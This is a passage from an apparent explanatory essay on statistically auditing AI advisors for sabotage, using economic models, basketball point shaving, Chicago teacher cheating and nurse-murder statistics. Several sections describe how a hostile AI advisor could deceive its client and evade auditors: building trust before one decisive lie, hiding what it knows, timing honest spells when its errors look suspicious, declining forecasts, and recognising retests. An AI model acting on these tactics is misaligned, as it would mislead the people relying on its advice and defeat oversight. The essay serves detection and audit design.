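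In a simplified example, suppose a hostile advisor would gain 1 unit from misleading the client on an ordinary decision, and its future influence is worth 30 units. If the client is sure to recognise a lie, the advisor tells the truth until lying about a decision would gain it more than 30 units. Until then its record is the same as an honest advisor's, so the record shows a difference only after the lie has done its damage.

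Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, an early period of building trust typically comes before the exploitation that destroys it. Their own model replaces the advisor with a spy, who has secret information but doesn't use it for a while, so that the target believes the spy is ignorant and acts more openly. An AI advisor might similarly hide how much it knows, which would make its merged forecasts look like the best it could do.

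A lie does less damage to an advisor's reputation when honest advisors also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. Investors struggle to tell whether a false announcement was a lie or an honest error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

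A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a client is 90% sure its advisor is honest and believes that a hostile one would reverse its advice one time in five. The last column shows how sure the client should be that the advisor is honest after it gets one yes-or-no prediction wrong.

| How often the advisor's information is right | Honest advisor's error rate | Hostile advisor's error rate | Client's confidence after one error |
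|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 66% |
| 70% | 30% | 38% | 88% |
| 55% | 45% | 47% | 90% |

If an advisor has perfect information, one error proves that the advisor lied. But if the advisor's information is right only 70% of the time, an error hardly changes the client's opinion of the advisor, and a lie that happens to come true improves the advisor's reputation.

If a hostile advisor keeps lying at the same rate, an auditor can eventually detect it from its accumulated errors. An auditor who knew that honest advisors are wrong 30% of the time would need about 270 predictions to detect an error rate of 38%. But the advisor can read its own record and tell the truth for a while whenever its errors begin to look suspicious.

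A client that relies on long-run averages is especially easy to exploit. In Jain and Perchet's example, the advisor gives forecasts as "low" or "high" instead of numbers. For the first half of the game, "low" means a 20% chance and "high" means 80%, and then the advisor swaps their meanings. The client judges each label by its entire history, so the average for "low" climbs only slowly from 20% towards 50%, and the client keeps choosing the wrong actions. The advisor's average payoff rises to about 2.57, compared with 2 from the best calibrated strategy. An auditor could catch the swap by testing recent records separately.

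### Weighting errors by the stakes

If an advisor saves its lies for important decisions, the auditor should give those decisions more weight. Let *e*ᵢ be the forecast error on decision *i* and *w*ᵢ the amount at stake. The weighted average error and its standard error, for independent outcomes with standard deviation σ, are:

average = Σ*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

standard error = σ × √(Σ*w*ᵢ²) / Σ*w*ᵢ

Suppose 760 of the company's 800 forecasts concern decisions worth 1 unit each, and the other 40 concern decisions worth 50 units each. Every event has a 50% chance of happening. The table compares an advisor that adds 20 points to the 40 important forecasts with one that adds 5 points to all 800.

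| Test | Power against 20 points on the 40 largest | Power against 5 points on all 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 9% | 81% |
| Weighted by stakes | 71% | 14% |
| Both, each at the 2.5% level | at least 61% | at least 72% |

Weighting makes the first advisor much easier to detect and the second much harder, because the 40 large decisions dominate the average and reduce the effective sample size to about 76. Running both tests gives up some power against each advisor, but neither can easily avoid detection. The auditor should set the weights using what the client knew before each decision, since a project's eventual cost may depend on whether it failed.

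Weighting can't solve the problem of a single decisive lie. If an advisor waits to lie until a decision worth more than all the others, the auditor has only one relevant outcome to examine, which is the most extreme case of the earlier limit for rare decisions.

It doesn't expose a merger either, if the stakes are unrelated to whether a project is weak or strong. The same is true of calibration decision loss, a measure Feng and Tang describe in their review of earlier work. This loss is the most any client could gain by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. In the project example that gain is zero, because projects with a forecast of 50% succeed half the time. A client that reviewed its own decisions would also find nothing to regret, since rejecting all 400 projects would have left it no better off.

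Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honesty the advisor's best strategy. They mention earlier tests, designed around the client's decision, that an ignorant expert can pass only if following its forecasts doesn't harm the client. But these tests address ignorance, and an advisor that merges projects is hiding some of what it knows.

### How audits can distort honest advice

Testing for bias can also make an honest advisor less candid. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, modelled a client who doesn't know whether an advisor is honest or always favours one decision. The advisor's information is right with probability γ, and the client believes the advisor is honest with probability λ. If an honest advisor reports truthfully, the client should interpret a favourable report as a probability of:

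(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

With γ at 80%, a client who fully trusts the advisor can put the chance that a favourable report is right at 80%. That chance falls to about 75% if the client is 90% sure the advisor can be trusted, and to 60% if the client is 50% sure.

A favourable report damages the advisor's reputation even when it proves correct, because a biased advisor always reports favourably. The client's trust falls from 90% to 88% after a correct favourable report and to 64% after a wrong one. An honest advisor that wants the client to listen in future therefore has a reason to withhold good news about the company. If it cares enough about its reputation, the client can't learn anything from its reports.

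Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of watching the advisor. A biased advisor behaves better when its reputation is at risk, and the client may learn which kind of advisor it has. Any of the three effects can be the largest. An auditor can probably reduce the loss by testing the errors in an advisor's forecasts instead of counting how often the forecasts favour the company. An honest advisor's favourable forecasts come true as often as it predicts they will.

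In an earlier working paper, Morris (1997) let the importance of decisions vary. In the model, an honest advisor can tell the truth about a decision that matters enough, despite the damage to its reputation, but advice on a decision that matters too little conveys no useful information. An honest advisor's record on minor questions may therefore contain distortions caused only by caution, which is another reason to examine the important decisions separately.

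## Telling sabotage from other causes of bias

With enough records, an auditor can be almost certain that an advisor overrates a company and still not know why. Several innocent causes produce the same errors as sabotage, so to tell them apart the auditor needs evidence that would differ depending on the cause. Economists had a long argument over this problem after one of them found signs of widespread cheating in college basketball.

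### Point shaving in college basketball

Bookmakers take bets on whether the stronger team will win by more than a certain number of points, called the spread. A player on that team can take a bribe to miss a few shots, so that his team still wins but by less than the spread. This is called point shaving, and like shading, it consists of small acts that are easy to explain away.

In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) looked for the practice in the scores of 44,120 games. He assumed that honest winning margins would fall symmetrically around the spread, so a 14-point favourite should win by 1 to 13 points as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Strong favourites won about as many games as expected, but too many of their wins fell short of the spread. Wolfers estimated that players had shaved points in about 6% of games with a strong favourite. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review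 of the dispute, that meant roughly 500 games between 1989 and 2005.

Luck was an unlikely explanation with so many games. In *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, Bernhardt and Heston (2010) asked whether the same pattern appeared where cheating was implausible. If gamblers had fixed a game, their bets on the weaker team should have pushed the spread down before the game started. The University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving* reports that the two economists compared 4,350 games in which the spread rose with 4,956 in which it fell or stayed the same. The patterns were very similar. They then examined games for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no spread, and estimated one from ratings of the teams' strength. Favourites still won by a little less than the estimated spread more often than by a little more.

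Bernhardt and Heston concluded that the pattern came mostly from teams trying to win. A team with a small lead near the end holds on to the ball, which protects the lead but makes a big win less likely. In *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, Gregory (2017) built a model of this behaviour from the first halves of real games and used it to simulate the second halves. None of the simulated teams cheated, but Wolfers's test estimated about as much point shaving among them as it had in the real games.

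The way players cheat provided another check. A player at the centre of a 1994 scandal told investigators that he had mainly slacked on defence. If many favourites had done that, their opponents should have scored more than expected, but a later study found that the opponents scored less. However, Diemer and Leeds (2013), in *Failing to Cover*, found results consistent with point shaving in the regular season but not in the national tournament, where players have more reason to win and more people are watching. According to the review, honest strategy can largely explain these results too.

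Point shaving does happen, however. In January 2026, prosecutors alleged that a group had bribed more than 39 players and fixed or tried to fix more than 29 college games over two seasons (U.S. Department of Justice, *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*). One of the accused organisers has since pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*). The group mostly bribed players on the weaker team, whereas Wolfers tested strong favourites.

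Even a test aimed at weaker teams would probably have missed the scheme. Wolfers's sample averaged about 2,760 games a season, so two seasons would contain about 5,500. About half of the 29 bribed teams would have fallen short of the spread anyway, so the fixes would have added about 15 failures, while chance alone typically moves the total number of failures by about 37. The prosecutors relied on alleged payments, messages and bets.

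An auditor of AI can copy Bernhardt and Heston by checking whether the same bias appears where the suspected motive is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours its developer's business partner. If the model overrates similar companies with no link to the developer just as much, or if other developers' models also overrate the partner, the business relationship probably isn't the cause.

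### When one kind of error costs more

A client may lose more from an error in one direction than the other, and a helpful advisor will take that into account. Suppose a client asks how much a project will cost, and each million pounds of underestimate does three times as much harm as a million of overestimate, because work has to stop while the client finds more money. The advisor should raise its forecast until the cost is three times as likely to come in below it as above it.

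If the advisor thinks the cost will be about £100 million, with a standard deviation of £10 million, its best forecast is therefore £106.7 million. Over many such projects, its average error would be −£6.7 million. The mean-error test would probably flag the advisor after fewer than 20 projects, even though the advisor had done what the client needed.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) developed a test that allows for this in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. In its simplest version, the forecaster's loss from an error of size |*e*| is:

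- α × |*e*| if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − α) × |*e*| if the outcome is below it

In the example, α is 0.75. The usual tests assume that α is 0.5, meaning that errors in both directions are equally bad. Elliott and his colleagues instead estimate α from the forecasts and then test whether the remaining errors are predictable. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008), they later found that even a small asymmetry can make an efficient forecaster fail the usual tests. The assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad may have caused most of the failures in the survey of output forecasts they examined.

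Some value of α will fit almost any constant tilt, so this explanation could also cover sabotage. The auditor should therefore estimate α from the advisor's other forecasts and check whether it also fits the suspected company. If costs come in below the forecast 75% of the time for other companies but only 65% of the time for this one, general caution doesn't explain the difference. About 160 forecasts for the company would be enough to detect this gap. The client can also avoid the problem by asking for the probabilities of several cost levels and applying its own view of which errors matter.

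### Skewed outcomes

Some forecasts look biased because the advisor and the auditor mean different things by "forecast". Suppose a company has an 80% chance of earning $1.00 a share and a 20% chance of losing $0.50. The median outcome is $1.00 and the mean is $0.70. An analyst who forecasts $1.00 will be exactly right four times out of five and will have the smallest possible average absolute error. But the average signed error (actual minus forecast) is −$0.30, which looks like strong optimism.

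In *Earnings Skewness and Analyst Forecast Bias* (2003), Gu and Wu argued that stock analysts may appear optimistic partly because they forecast median earnings rather than the mean. They found that the bias was related to how skewed companies' earnings were. The extreme errors that dominated the averages in Abarbanell and Lehavy's data could partly be due to skewed earnings.

The median error helps separate the two explanations. It would be zero for the honest analyst in the example, but −5 cents for an analyst who added 5 cents to every forecast. The client should also state whether it wants a mean or a median. Yes-or-no questions avoid the ambiguity if the client asks for a probability.

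### Questions missing from the record

An honest advisor can also look biased if some of its forecasts are missing from the audit. Suppose it correctly gives each of 1,000 licence applications a 55% chance of approval, and 550 are approved and 450 refused. Regulators announce refusals quickly but take longer over approvals, so by the time of the audit all 450 refusals are public but only 450 of the approvals are. The auditor sees 900 outcomes, half of them approvals, and concludes that the forecasts were 5 points too high, a gap of three standard errors.

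The auditor can prevent this by waiting until every question in a batch has passed its deadline. If that isn't possible, the auditor can check how much the missing outcomes could change the result. Here, if all 100 unresolved applications turned out to be approvals, the gap would disappear.

The client's choices can also distort the record. Suppose every project has a 50% chance of success, and the advisor's honest misjudgements have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the client goes ahead only when the forecast is above 50%, the projects with known outcomes will have an average forecast of about 54%. The advisor appears 4 points too optimistic because the client selected its overestimates. If the client treats all companies alike, the bias will be similar for each, so comparing the suspected company with others should remove most of it.

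An advisor could sabotage its advice by declining to give a forecast whenever an honest answer would hurt a particular company. The auditor should therefore count refusals as well as errors for each company.

### Rare events that didn't happen

In the running example, an advisor gives a 55% chance to 800 events that affect a company, and only about half of them happen. An honest advisor could produce this record. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance of a government rescue, after which every event would happen, and that without a rescue each event has a 50% chance. The right forecast for each event is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

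In nine years out of ten there is no rescue, and the advisor seems to have added 5 points to each forecast. In the tenth year all 800 events happen, and the forecasts look far too low. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, whose futures price reflected the possibility of a devaluation years before it happened in 1976. More forecasts from the same year don't help, because they all depend on whether the same rescue happens.

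The client can instead ask for separate forecasts of the chance of a rescue and the chance of each event without one. The auditor can then test the second forecast against the 800 outcomes. A dishonest advisor could still invent the 10% chance of a rescue, and one year without a rescue would be almost no evidence against it. To judge such claims, the auditor would have to collect many unrelated events that the advisor gave about a 10% chance and count how many happened.

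### Preferences absorbed in training

Language models learn from text in which some companies appear much more often, and more favourably, than others. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, measured how this affects product recommendations. They showed three commercial models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a well-known brand name, and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials, although nobody had planted a preference for it.

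The preference was absolute but weak, since an invented brand won half the time when its rating was only 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. When Chu and Hou varied quality, position and brand together, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. The models seem to have used brand mainly to break ties.

This is a problem for the choice models described earlier, which get most of their information from close decisions. An absorbed preference has the most influence in those decisions, so an established company could win nearly all of them without any sabotage. As with the name-swapping test, the auditor should compare the company with others of similar reputation. The comparison has to use the same AI model because the preference varies between models. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand beat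 the known one 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

A company can also mislead an honest advisor by putting false claims in its product description. When Chu and Hou added fabricated clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the brand won 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without any persuasive text. An auditor who looked only at the recommendations might blame the advisor, but the log's context field would show the false claim.

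Auditors who question a model can find unplanted preferences too. In Talaei and colleagues' experiments with planted preferences for owls and Fanta, auditing agents reported an unplanted bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, and in about 60% of those sessions it was their only conclusion. The bias could have been a harmless tendency of the model or a product of the conversations. The instructions also encouraged suspicion by telling one agent that the model had a planted preference and the other that it might.

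A rule that flagged a model after any positive session would have been useless here, because an audit with a 25% chance of reporting the nuclear bias in each session would almost always report it at least once in 30 independent sessions. Counting positive sessions is better but may not distinguish this bias from a planted one, because the same kind of audit found the real planted preferences in only about a third of sessions before amplification. Running the same audit on the base model would help, since later tampering can't have caused a preference the base model already had. Talaei and colleagues chose Fanta partly because the base model didn't already favour it.

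### Retesting Chicago's classrooms

When a class's test scores rise sharply, someone may have changed the pupils' answers, but the main innocent explanation is an excellent teacher. Chicago's public schools found a more direct way to tell the two apart. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

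Jacob and Levitt looked for large gains together with suspicious answers, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong. This was still indirect evidence, like the basketball scores. But *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the school system then let them check it. Three to four weeks after the 2002 tests, specially trained staff gave selected classes a different version of the exam and kept close control of the answer sheets.

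Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports that 76 of the 117 classes retested were under suspicion. Of these, 51 had large gains and suspicious answers, 21 had only suspicious answers, and 4 were the subject of anonymous accusations. The remaining classes were controls. Some had large gains but ordinary answers, and Jacob and Levitt had picked the others at random.

Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, but the controls kept almost all their gains. The controls with large gains are the most important comparison, because they show that big improvements don't normally disappear on a second test. The pupils and their knowledge were almost unchanged at the retest, but there was no opportunity to cheat, so bad luck or a different style of teaching couldn't easily explain the difference.

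A fall in scores didn't show whether a teacher, an administrator or a principal had cheated, so the school system used the results to open investigations into 29 classrooms. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that six teachers had lost their jobs and three principals had been reprimanded. Before this, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which the city had disciplined anyone for such cheating.

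An auditor could ask an AI advisor the same questions about the company again in a setting where biased answers would achieve nothing, such as an exercise whose results no decision-maker will see. Bias from an honest misjudgement should remain, while strategic bias might disappear. The auditor doesn't need to know the outcomes, so this test could take as few questions as the comparison with a reference forecaster.

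The comparison with Chicago is imperfect because the advisor still writes the answers in a retest. The school system removed the opportunity to cheat, whereas an auditor can remove only the advisor's reason to cheat. An advisor that recognised the retest could keep giving biased answers and appear sincerely mistaken. A bias that disappears is therefore more informative than one that persists, provided the auditor also retests questions about other companies to check that the new setting doesn't change every answer.

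### How many alarms are true

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when sabotage is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 advisors are sabotaging their advice, and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag about 8 of the 10 saboteurs and 50 of the 990 honest advisors, so only about 14% of its alarms will be true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds that an advisor is a saboteur are 10 to 990. The test raises an alarm for 80% of saboteurs and 5% of honest advisors, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 16. The odds become 160 to 990, which is a probability of 14%. Nobody knows the real proportion of saboteurs among AI advisors, and if it were only one in 1,000, the probability after an alarm would be less than 2%.

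This calculation assumes that honest advisors fail only through bad luck. Suppose instead that a tenth of them (99) have a tilt as large as the saboteurs' for one of the innocent reasons above. The table gives the expected number of alarms.

| Test | Saboteurs | Honest but tilted | Honest and unlucky | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% false positives, no innocent tilts | 8 | 0 | 50 | 14% |
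| The same test, with innocent tilts | 8 | 79 | 45 | 6% |
| Ten times as many records, 0.1% false positives, with innocent tilts | 10 | 99 | 1 | 9% |

Collecting ten times as many records almost rules out chance as an explanation, but more than 90% of the alarms are still false. The larger test correctly identifies 109 advisors with a tilt, but it doesn't show which 10 of them intended it.

Repeating the test on new records has the same limitation. A second test at the original standard would raise the share of true alarms from 14% to 72% if there were no innocent tilts, but only from 6% to 9% if there were. A follow-up whose result depends on the cause of the tilt does much better. If a controlled retest confirmed 80% of the saboteurs and cleared 90% of the honest advisors, tilted or not, about a third of the remaining alarms would be true, which would justify an investigation but not an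 accusation.

### Investigating after an alarm

Hospitals face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die during one nurse's shifts. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse whose case began with tables comparing medical incidents with her shifts. She received a life sentence, but in 2010 a court declared her innocent.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, explains why cases in which medical staff are suspected of killing patients are harder to investigate than most murders. Usually it is clear that a murder took place, and investigators have to find out who committed it. In these cases they must first ask whether the deaths could have had other causes, and only then whether the suspect was responsible.

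An auditor should keep the same two questions separate. The first is whether an innocent cause could explain the bias. If none could, the second is who or what was responsible. The model may have acted on a goal of its own, or someone may have tampered with its training data or written its instructions to favour the company. Answering the second question requires evidence from outside the output record, such as the emails in the stock analysts' case.

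In Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023), the statistician Richard Gill, one of the report's authors, also warns that investigators who see a suspicious cluster of deaths may assume there is a murderer and focus on evidence that supports this. Hospitals often check early on who was on duty, and senior doctors may then reread the patients' notes. A doctor who knows which deaths happened on the suspect's shifts could easily find those deaths more suspicious.

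Audits of advice involve similar judgements, such as whether a project succeeded or a rejected supplier was better. The people making these judgements shouldn't know which company the auditor suspects or what the advisor recommended. They also need to understand the subject. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases* likewise calls for expert witnesses with appropriate qualifications.

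Auditors should write down what each rival explanation predicts before collecting more evidence, then test those predictions on records other than the ones that triggered the alarm. They should also save the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it received, so they can retest it.

The client can protect itself before the investigation ends, because two steps make sense whether the advisor is dishonest or merely wrong. It can seek a second opinion on decisions that affect the company, and it can correct the forecasts if their bias has stayed the same in new records.
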